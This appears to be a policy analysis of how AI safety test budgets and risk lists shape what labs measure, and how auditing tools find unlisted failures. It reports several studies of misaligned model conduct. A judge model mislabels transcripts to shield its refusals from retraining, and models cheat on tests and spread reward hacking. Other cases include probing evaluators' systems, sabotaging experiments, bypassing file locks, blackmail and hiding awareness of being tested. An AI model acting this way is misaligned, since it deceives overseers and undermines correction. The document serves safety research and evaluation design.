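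OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion. Its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, included persuasion tests for o1 in December 2024 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In one test, a model played a con artist and tried to get another model to hand over money. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories. The system card for o3 and o4-mini, published a day later, reported Preparedness results for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and self-improvement, but none for persuasion.

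Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The company's earlier framework results for Gemini 2.5 Pro covered weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and deceptive alignment. Its November framework report for Gemini 3 Pro also covered manipulation.

One company stopped publishing these tests when it dropped its category, and the other started when it added one. An industry-wide change in concern about manipulation couldn't easily explain both, because the companies moved in opposite directions within five months, but there are other explanations for each change.

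OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations. It may have spent at least as much on the problem as before, but on investigators instead of testers. It may also have kept running the persuasion tests without publishing the results.

Google DeepMind researchers published persuasion tests of earlier Gemini models in 2024, before the framework had a manipulation category, and the company presented the category it added in 2025 as building on its manipulation research. In this case the tests may have led to the category. But the EU's Code, which Google signed, also requires companies to assess harmful manipulation, so the law could have prompted both the new category and the new results. The law does seem to have influenced OpenAI, which brought manipulation back in its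 Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 as one of the Code's four risks.

The two changes are good evidence that a category affects what a company reports, but much weaker evidence that it affects spending, because neither company has disclosed what it spent on these tests before and after each change.

A company can also pay for extensive tests of a risk before it adds a category for that risk, as Anthropic did with misalignment. In May 2025, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4, although its policy had no separate threshold for misaligned systems until later. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes the assessment as 30 pages long and the first comprehensive one in the industry. The assessment covered systematic deception, hidden goals, sandbagging and subtle sabotage, among other things, and an outside organisation,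 Apollo Research, did further tests.

### How strong is the evidence for loss of control?

Whether alignment failures deserve more money depends partly on how likely they are to cause serious harm. In October 2026, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help a model escape human control (*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, 2026). Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it was supposed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

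A study counted as "speculative" if it had an insufficient score on any question. A study that mostly scored "proceed with caution" made the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on its result. The overall verdicts were cautious.

| Property | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Seven assessments, many with artificial prompts |
| Reward hacking | Weakly plausible | Two studies that agree, with low rates |
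| Agency, persuasion, self-preservation, and learning the wrong goal in training | Weakly plausible | Few studies or narrow experiments |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Two studies that point in opposite directions |
| Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | Weakly implausible | The most rigorous study found against it |

No study scored well on whether its result would hold outside the experiment. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, so the review is hard to dismiss as biased toward finding nothing.

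Uuk and colleagues use "weakly plausible" to describe the quality and direction of the evidence. They don't estimate a probability, so the term shouldn't be read as "unlikely". The review covers only models available up to mid-2025, so it doesn't include the agents that broke into Hugging Face and can't show how aware today's models are of being tested. It may also over-represent striking results, since studies that find nothing attract less attention.

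The review concentrates on capabilities, partly because there was too little research on propensities to assess. If funders divide their budgets according to the evidence, they will pay for few studies of what models do unprompted, and the evidence will stay thin. Some of the best evidence may also be impossible to get responsibly. A researcher can measure how often a chatbot explains a dangerous recipe, but shouldn't release a model onto the internet to test whether anyone can stop it. Uuk and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators not expect the same standard of proof for every type of risk.

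They advise regulators to invest steadily in better evaluations without taking resources away from risks with stronger evidence behind them. They also point out that some tests apply to more than one risk. A test of persuasion, for instance, is relevant both to a model that manipulates its developers and to a criminal who uses a model to manipulate voters. They would prioritise tests of what models do over tests that ask models about themselves, because a model can memorise facts about itself without understanding its situation.

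### Lessons from a chimpanzee

In a 2025 paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues made a harsher criticism, comparing research on AI scheming to 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. Researchers at the time were impressed by signs that seemed to show grammar, but one of them studied recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that many of the signs followed prompts from the teachers. Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in work on scheming: a readiness to attribute human motives, too much reliance on anecdotes and too little theory about what scheming is.

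This is a serious objection to some well-known demonstrations. If testers tell a model to achieve its goal no matter what, then offer it one dishonest way to do so, its dishonesty may show mainly that it follows instructions. The obvious remedy is to add a control, such as the same task without the forceful instruction.

But controls make testing more expensive. Suppose a model deceives in 1 per cent of ordinary runs and 2 per cent of runs under pressure. A tester would need about 2,300 runs in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A funder who accepted the criticism might therefore pay for fewer demonstrations but spend more on each. Cutting the budget because the existing studies are poor would make it harder to do better ones.

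### The argument from severity

The main argument for spending more on tests for loss of control is that such a failure could be disastrous and impossible to reverse. A small chance of an enormous loss can matter more than a larger chance of a moderate one. Suppose one failure has a 10 per cent chance of costing €10 million, and another has a 0.1 per cent chance of costing €100 billion. The expected losses are €1 million and €100 million, so the rarer failure looks a hundred times as important.

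The result depends entirely on the 0.1 per cent chance. If the true chance were one in a million, the expected loss would be €100,000 and the order would reverse. Nobody has measured this chance for loss of control, and the review of 19 studies doesn't provide it. The same reasoning could justify almost any amount of spending on almost any imagined catastrophe. Uuk and colleagues accept that a society that tried to prevent every imaginable risk would run out of resources, so they also consider plausibility and whether safeguards are available.

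A test is worth paying for if its result could change a decision, such as whether to release a model or give it access to a company's servers. Expected loss isn't quite the right measure of that. The case for testing for alignment failures is therefore stronger than it would be if it rested only on their uncertain probabilities. Companies are deciding now how much access to give their agents, and a credible sabotage test could change those decisions even if catastrophe were very unlikely.

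Recent incidents strengthen the case for testing how agents behave when they can't finish a task honestly. In one, agents taking part in a hacking test with the usual filters off broke into a real company, Hugging Face. A single incident under those conditions can't provide a failure rate for ordinary use, but it does justify paying for these tests, which would have seemed much more speculative a year earlier.

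### The harms that people already suffer

Others think severe risks already get too much attention. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) argue from a human rights perspective that warnings of future catastrophe have pushed aside the question of what AI is doing to people now. In their view, taxonomies reflect what institutions with their own interests choose to measure. They argue that treating risk as something inside a model makes it a technical problem for AI companies and their experts, and leaves less room to ask who is accountable and how people can get redress.

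They don't examine budgets, and the figures here only partly support their argument. In the EU's tender, sociotechnical risks received €1.2 million of the €8 million assigned to particular risks, and the four severe risks shared the rest. The timing of the AI Act fits their argument better, since the EU is already enforcing the Act's systemic-risk rules but has postponed those for high-risk uses such as credit scoring.

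The six published benchmarks that companies cite most often contain tens of thousands of questions on social bias and none on evading human oversight, so lists of severe risks are very unlikely to have crowded out tests for bias. However, bias questions cost very little to run, and having many of them doesn't mean that anyone acts on the results.

Domino and Weedon argue that much of the coverage of the Hugging Face break-in focused on rogue AI, which drew attention away from the people who designed the exercise. OpenAI later acknowledged that an internal team had noticed an agent from the experiment accessing the internet in May, two months before the attack. More tests wouldn't have helped if nobody acted on what an earlier one had revealed. A company with a budget for loss-of-control risks might do better to pay someone to follow up such reports and give that person the authority to stop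 an experiment.

The same money can sometimes pay to test for both present harms and alignment failures. If a bank's AI assistant reviews 200 transactions, skips a fraudulent one and reports that it checked them all, a customer may lose their savings. Loss-of-control researchers also want to understand this behaviour, so a test that planted known frauds among the transactions would be useful to them as well as to people who study present harms. A list of severe risks would probably leave this test out, and a list of rights might too, so the bank would have to choose to pay for it without either list requiring it.

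## How can testers find failures that no list names?

Testers have tried to find unlisted failures by letting AI models explore, inviting the public to help test, starting from what the system is meant to do, looking for gaps in a grid, and studying past incidents. Most of these methods still rely on a list at some point, though often a looser one.

### How an auditing model explores

Anthropic argues that testers who can examine only a handful of behaviours will probably miss much of what matters. In October 2025 it released Petri, a free tool that uses AI models to automate most of open-ended red teaming. A researcher writes a "seed instruction", a short description in plain language of something to investigate. One model, the auditor, then plans a scenario and simulates everything in it except the model under test, including the user's messages, a company's software and the results that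 software returns. It can also rewind a conversation and try something else. Another model, the judge, scores each transcript for traits such as deception and picks out the most worrying ones for people to read.

For the bank, a seed might be "give the assistant a long, dull checking job and see how it reports on the work". It wouldn't need to mention skipped transactions. The transcript would show which records the assistant had opened, so a judge or a human reader could notice that it had skipped some, even without expecting it to.

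In a first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. As in earlier tests, some models tried to report their fictional employers for wrongdoing. Anthropic then varied the details and found that models sometimes tried to report acts that were explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or dumping clean water into the sea. A tester who only counted the reports would have missed this. Anthropic suspects that the models were partly following a familiar story pattern.

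Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 seeds, including some on collusion between agents. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that xAI's Grok 4 often did things nobody had asked for and misrepresented them when questioned. Separate scores for initiative and deception wouldn't show that the two occurred together. Anthropic says Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

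### Failures that turned up during other work

Some of the most useful discoveries came from reading transcripts that testers had collected for another purpose. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers reviewing Petri audits noticed that a judge model had mislabeled some transcripts. They designed an experiment to find out why.

Judge models read 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. They had to say whether the model had followed the instruction, so the right answer was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use non-compliant transcripts to train future models out of such behaviour, Claude Mythos Preview, one of the judges, gave the wrong label 85.6 per cent of the time. When the prompt said that developers would train against "compliant" transcripts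 instead, it gave the wrong label to the same transcripts 16.7 per cent of the time. In some of its written reasoning, it acknowledged the refusal and chose the false label to protect that behaviour.

A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7 per cent, but the model then usually declined to give a label. Models from other companies mislabelled far less often, though the comparison isn't quite fair because Lynch and colleagues had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to care about.

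This behaviour would fit under model deception, but a tester who started from that category would probably have examined the model doing the work rather than the one marking it. The behaviour also affects audits. When Lynch and colleagues asked Petri's auditor to add a label to its report, Claude Opus 4.6 got the label wrong in all ten runs under the first version of the prompt and in none under the reversed version.

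The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came across cheating while testing AI models' hacking skills. It had accidentally made one task impossible to solve, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI has since used an automated monitor to look for cheating, and treats the counts as minimums because the monitor may miss cases.

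### Inviting the public

Some organisers have brought in outsiders to counter in-house teams' preference for the developers' own harm categories. In October 2025, Kennedy and colleagues described three public exercises. The first, the pilot with NIST that tested a meal planner, a travel adviser and a film guide, was a contest to make three language models break their rules as often as possible. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enter. The organisers chose the team for the second exercise, at a security conference, from the 30 top scorers in the first. This team tested office software that four organisations had submitted.

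The third exercise, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, covered nine countries and languages. Participants looked for bias specific to a language or culture, which an English-speaking team might not recognise as bias. The results also supplied data for new benchmarks, so a failure that a member of the public finds can later become part of a fixed test.

The paper describes the designs but gives no failure rates, so it can't show how much the public found that an in-house team would have missed. The organisers also chose the targets in advance (spoilers, six risk categories or cultural bias), so participants could more easily contribute new ways to cause a failure than new kinds of failure.

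### Starting from the system's job

*LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) presents software from IBM Research that starts from a description of what a system is for. The software combines this description with a risk to make a claim, such as "unfair discrimination is a risk in a car's speech-command system". It splits the claim into smaller ones about parts of the system's job and searches the web for evidence for and against each. If the evidence supports more than half of the smaller claims, the software classifies the risk as relevant. It records the result and the sources on a "risk card".

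Tirupathi and colleagues tested LITMUS on 320 pairs of uses and risks. They based 200 on real incidents, rewritten as if nothing had happened yet, and had ChatGPT write the other 120, in which the risk didn't apply. LITMUS scored 0.91 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of real risks found with the share of warnings that were right.

| Wording of the claim | Real risks missed, out of 200 | False warnings, out of 120 | F1 score |
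|---|---|---|---|
| "X is a risk" | 4 | 33 | 0.91 |
| "X is not a risk" | 23 | 11 | 0.91 |

The score stayed the same when the researchers reversed the wording, but with the second wording a bank would see fewer false warnings and miss almost six times as many real risks. An ordinary language model scored 0.92 with the first wording, so LITMUS's sources, which a person can check, are a more useful advantage there than its accuracy. Only a third of the 75 citations the researchers checked from the ordinary model matched a real paper's title.

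LITMUS still relies on a fixed list of risks, the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. It also gives the same verdict to a risk that nobody has written about as to one that the evidence rules out. Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge that a risk with no record may be the most important one to flag. LITMUS can miss well-known failures too. The property company Zillow closed its home-buying business after inaccurate price predictions, but LITMUS found papers about accurate price prediction and ruled out the risk.

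A risk card is also not a test, so someone at the bank would still have to turn each relevant risk into one.

### Looking for empty cells

A list arranged by dimensions can reveal combinations that nobody has considered. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six risks along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether humans or AI systems cause it, and whether it involves one agent or several. Chin classes only gradual loss of control as a multi-agent risk and leaves open whether humans or AI cause it, so none of the six is specifically a risk that several AI agents create together. The break-in at Hugging Face, ten months after the paper, would be an example of this missing combination.

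Chin doesn't claim that the six risks cover everything, and calls the choice of dimensions subjective. Placing a risk along those dimensions can also be difficult. For example, Chin's text describes the "order" of gradual loss of control (whether it is a direct or knock-on effect) as variable, but the summary table lists it as direct.

Li and colleagues sorted their 40 benchmarks by the source of pressure, which is a more practical dimension for testing agents. Testers could apply it to the bank's assistant to derive five tests for the same false report.

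| Source of pressure | What might lead to a false report |
|---|---|
| The user | A manager wants the results in five minutes |
| The environment | A payment reference contains an instruction to skip transactions |
| Incentives | The supplier rewards fast reports with no open questions |
| Other agents | The bank has already accepted another assistant's incomplete check |
| The agent itself | Nothing unusual happens, but the assistant stops early |

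A security team would probably think of the hidden instruction first. The table gives the team a reason to try the other four. If the team added columns for sabotage, power-seeking and reward hacking, it would have 20 combinations and could mark the ones it had tested.

An empty cell doesn't prove there is a danger, since some combinations may never occur. A grid also can't show that a row is missing. For example, an agent may lose an instruction when software summarises its memory. None of these five pressures causes that failure, so a team could fill every cell and never test for it.

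### Learning from incidents

Real incidents can suggest entries that nobody thought to put on a list. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses AI models to rate each case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. Its *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13 kinds of harm, including physical harm, property damage and financial loss, each with five severity levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten are based on a taxonomy from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The tracker added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A tester could sort the cases by severity and check which of the worst ones current tests would have caught.

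The 13 categories describe damage, not its cause. Suppose the assistant skipped 150 transactions that all turned out to be legitimate, and the bank reported the case anyway. The rating for financial loss would be "negligible", the level that also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type. The harm ratings would not show that an AI system had misled its operators. The tracker's other views sort the same incidents by cause and by the MIT repository's risk domains, so they are a better starting point for a tester interested in alignment failures.

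The ratings also depend on voluntary reports, and because they cover one incident at a time, they leave out harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. MIT AI Incident Tracker says its AI ratings agree with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and advises readers to treat trends as indicative. Testers who read the reports themselves can add a category for failures that don't fit the existing categories, as Cisco did in September 2026.

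### When cheating spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. Agents could pass that test only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the answer it expected. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. In some experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work.

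The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used in most of the 17 experiments.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, so nearly all the agents in the last row had seen a cheat marked as rejected, yet a third of them still cheated.

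A tester working from the category "reward hacking" would probably run one agent at a time, find that the model cheats 7 per cent of the time, and conclude that cheating is rare. Under the same rules, the model cheated almost every time once it saw another agent get away with it. Vaid therefore recommends that evaluations let agents see one another's graded work.

Agents might have copied the accepted cheat because they took acceptance as permission, or simply because it showed them code that passed. To separate these explanations, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed the record's description of it. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent, so permission seems to matter, but most agents still used the cheat. Warnings helped mainly when they came early. After a warning from an honest agent, 20 per cent cheated if the cheat was unlabelled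 in the record, and 82 per cent if it was marked as accepted.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But when those agents moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated. In a separate experiment, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat that was accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record.

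The effect varied between models. A single accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's rate from 17 to 58 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. It is therefore still unknown whether a bank's assistants would copy one another's incomplete checks, but a team could now test this.

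### Why exploratory results are hard to compare

The freedom that helps an auditing model find surprises also makes its scores unstable. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave Petri's auditor extra material and left the tested models unchanged. In one pairing of auditor and tested model, the reward-hacking score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale when the auditor could read records of the tested model's performance on a related benchmark. A summary of the benchmark alone produced most of that increase, so the auditor had apparently learned more about how to provoke cheating than about the model. In another pairing, giving the auditor real software to draw on reduced the score from 4.8 to 1.3.

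Two careful teams could therefore use the same tool on the same model and reach opposite conclusions. Anthropic warns that Petri's absolute scores depend on a "largely arbitrary" mix of seeds, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing models that went through the same audit.

Even then, the scenarios may be better at exposing failures in some models than in others. In a scenario set at a fictional AI company, Lynch and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with an experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. Only one of the other 11 models did anything similar, and only once. But the researchers had developed the scenario mainly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a low rate for another model may mean only that nobody had searched as hard for its weaknesses.

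The search also starts from the testers' interests. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes Petri as testing "researcher-specified misalignment hypotheses". Anthropic advises people writing seeds to brainstorm, read about incidents and other safety research, and talk to colleagues. This will tend to produce seeds about what safety researchers already discuss, which would differ from those a fraud investigator would write.

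### When the model suspects a test

Any test of behaviour is less informative if the model recognises it and acts differently. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, is now common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The model may have considered this without believing it, and the figure doesn't show what it would have done if it hadn't considered the possibility.

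Anthropic's own audits come a little closer to measuring the effect. In 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that these percentages give neither the size of the effect nor its direction.

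Evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they suspect a test. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of evaluation awareness, and its rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario rose from zero to about 7 per cent. That suggests the awareness had made the model look safer than it was. But Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs at the fictional company, and it secretly interfered in seven of those 12, compared with four of the other eight. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether Claude models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in one set of tests because of better training or because they were aware of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

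Testers can't rely on models to say when they suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but said so in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

One response is to make the tests more realistic. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote its seeds and added a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. Together these changes reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3 per cent. But they also made the opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models seem to have missed them. A lower rate of misbehaviour could therefore mean that a model behaved better or that it didn't notice the opportunities.

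Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, had an auditor take over partway through real coding sessions. In 900 audits of three models, no model said outright that it was in a test, though in five audits a model seemed unsure. An AI judge compared the audits with other real sessions and found them almost exactly as convincing as the sessions they continued, and much more convincing than scenarios an auditor had invented from scratch. Because Opus 4.6 seldom disclosed what it had recognised, the lack of such statements is weaker evidence of realism than the judge's comparison.

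In the audits, all three models sometimes got around a file lock. After Lim and Neo added a written rule against this, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped, but Kimi K3 didn't. The audits were more realistic, but each tested for one narrow behaviour chosen in advance, which left testers less freedom to explore.

Lim and Neo point out that Anthropic and OpenAI have found similar overreach by monitoring how their models behave in real work inside the companies. Outside testers can't see the companies' records, but the bank could monitor its own assistant the same way. The assistant would be doing real work, though it might still respond as if it were being tested.
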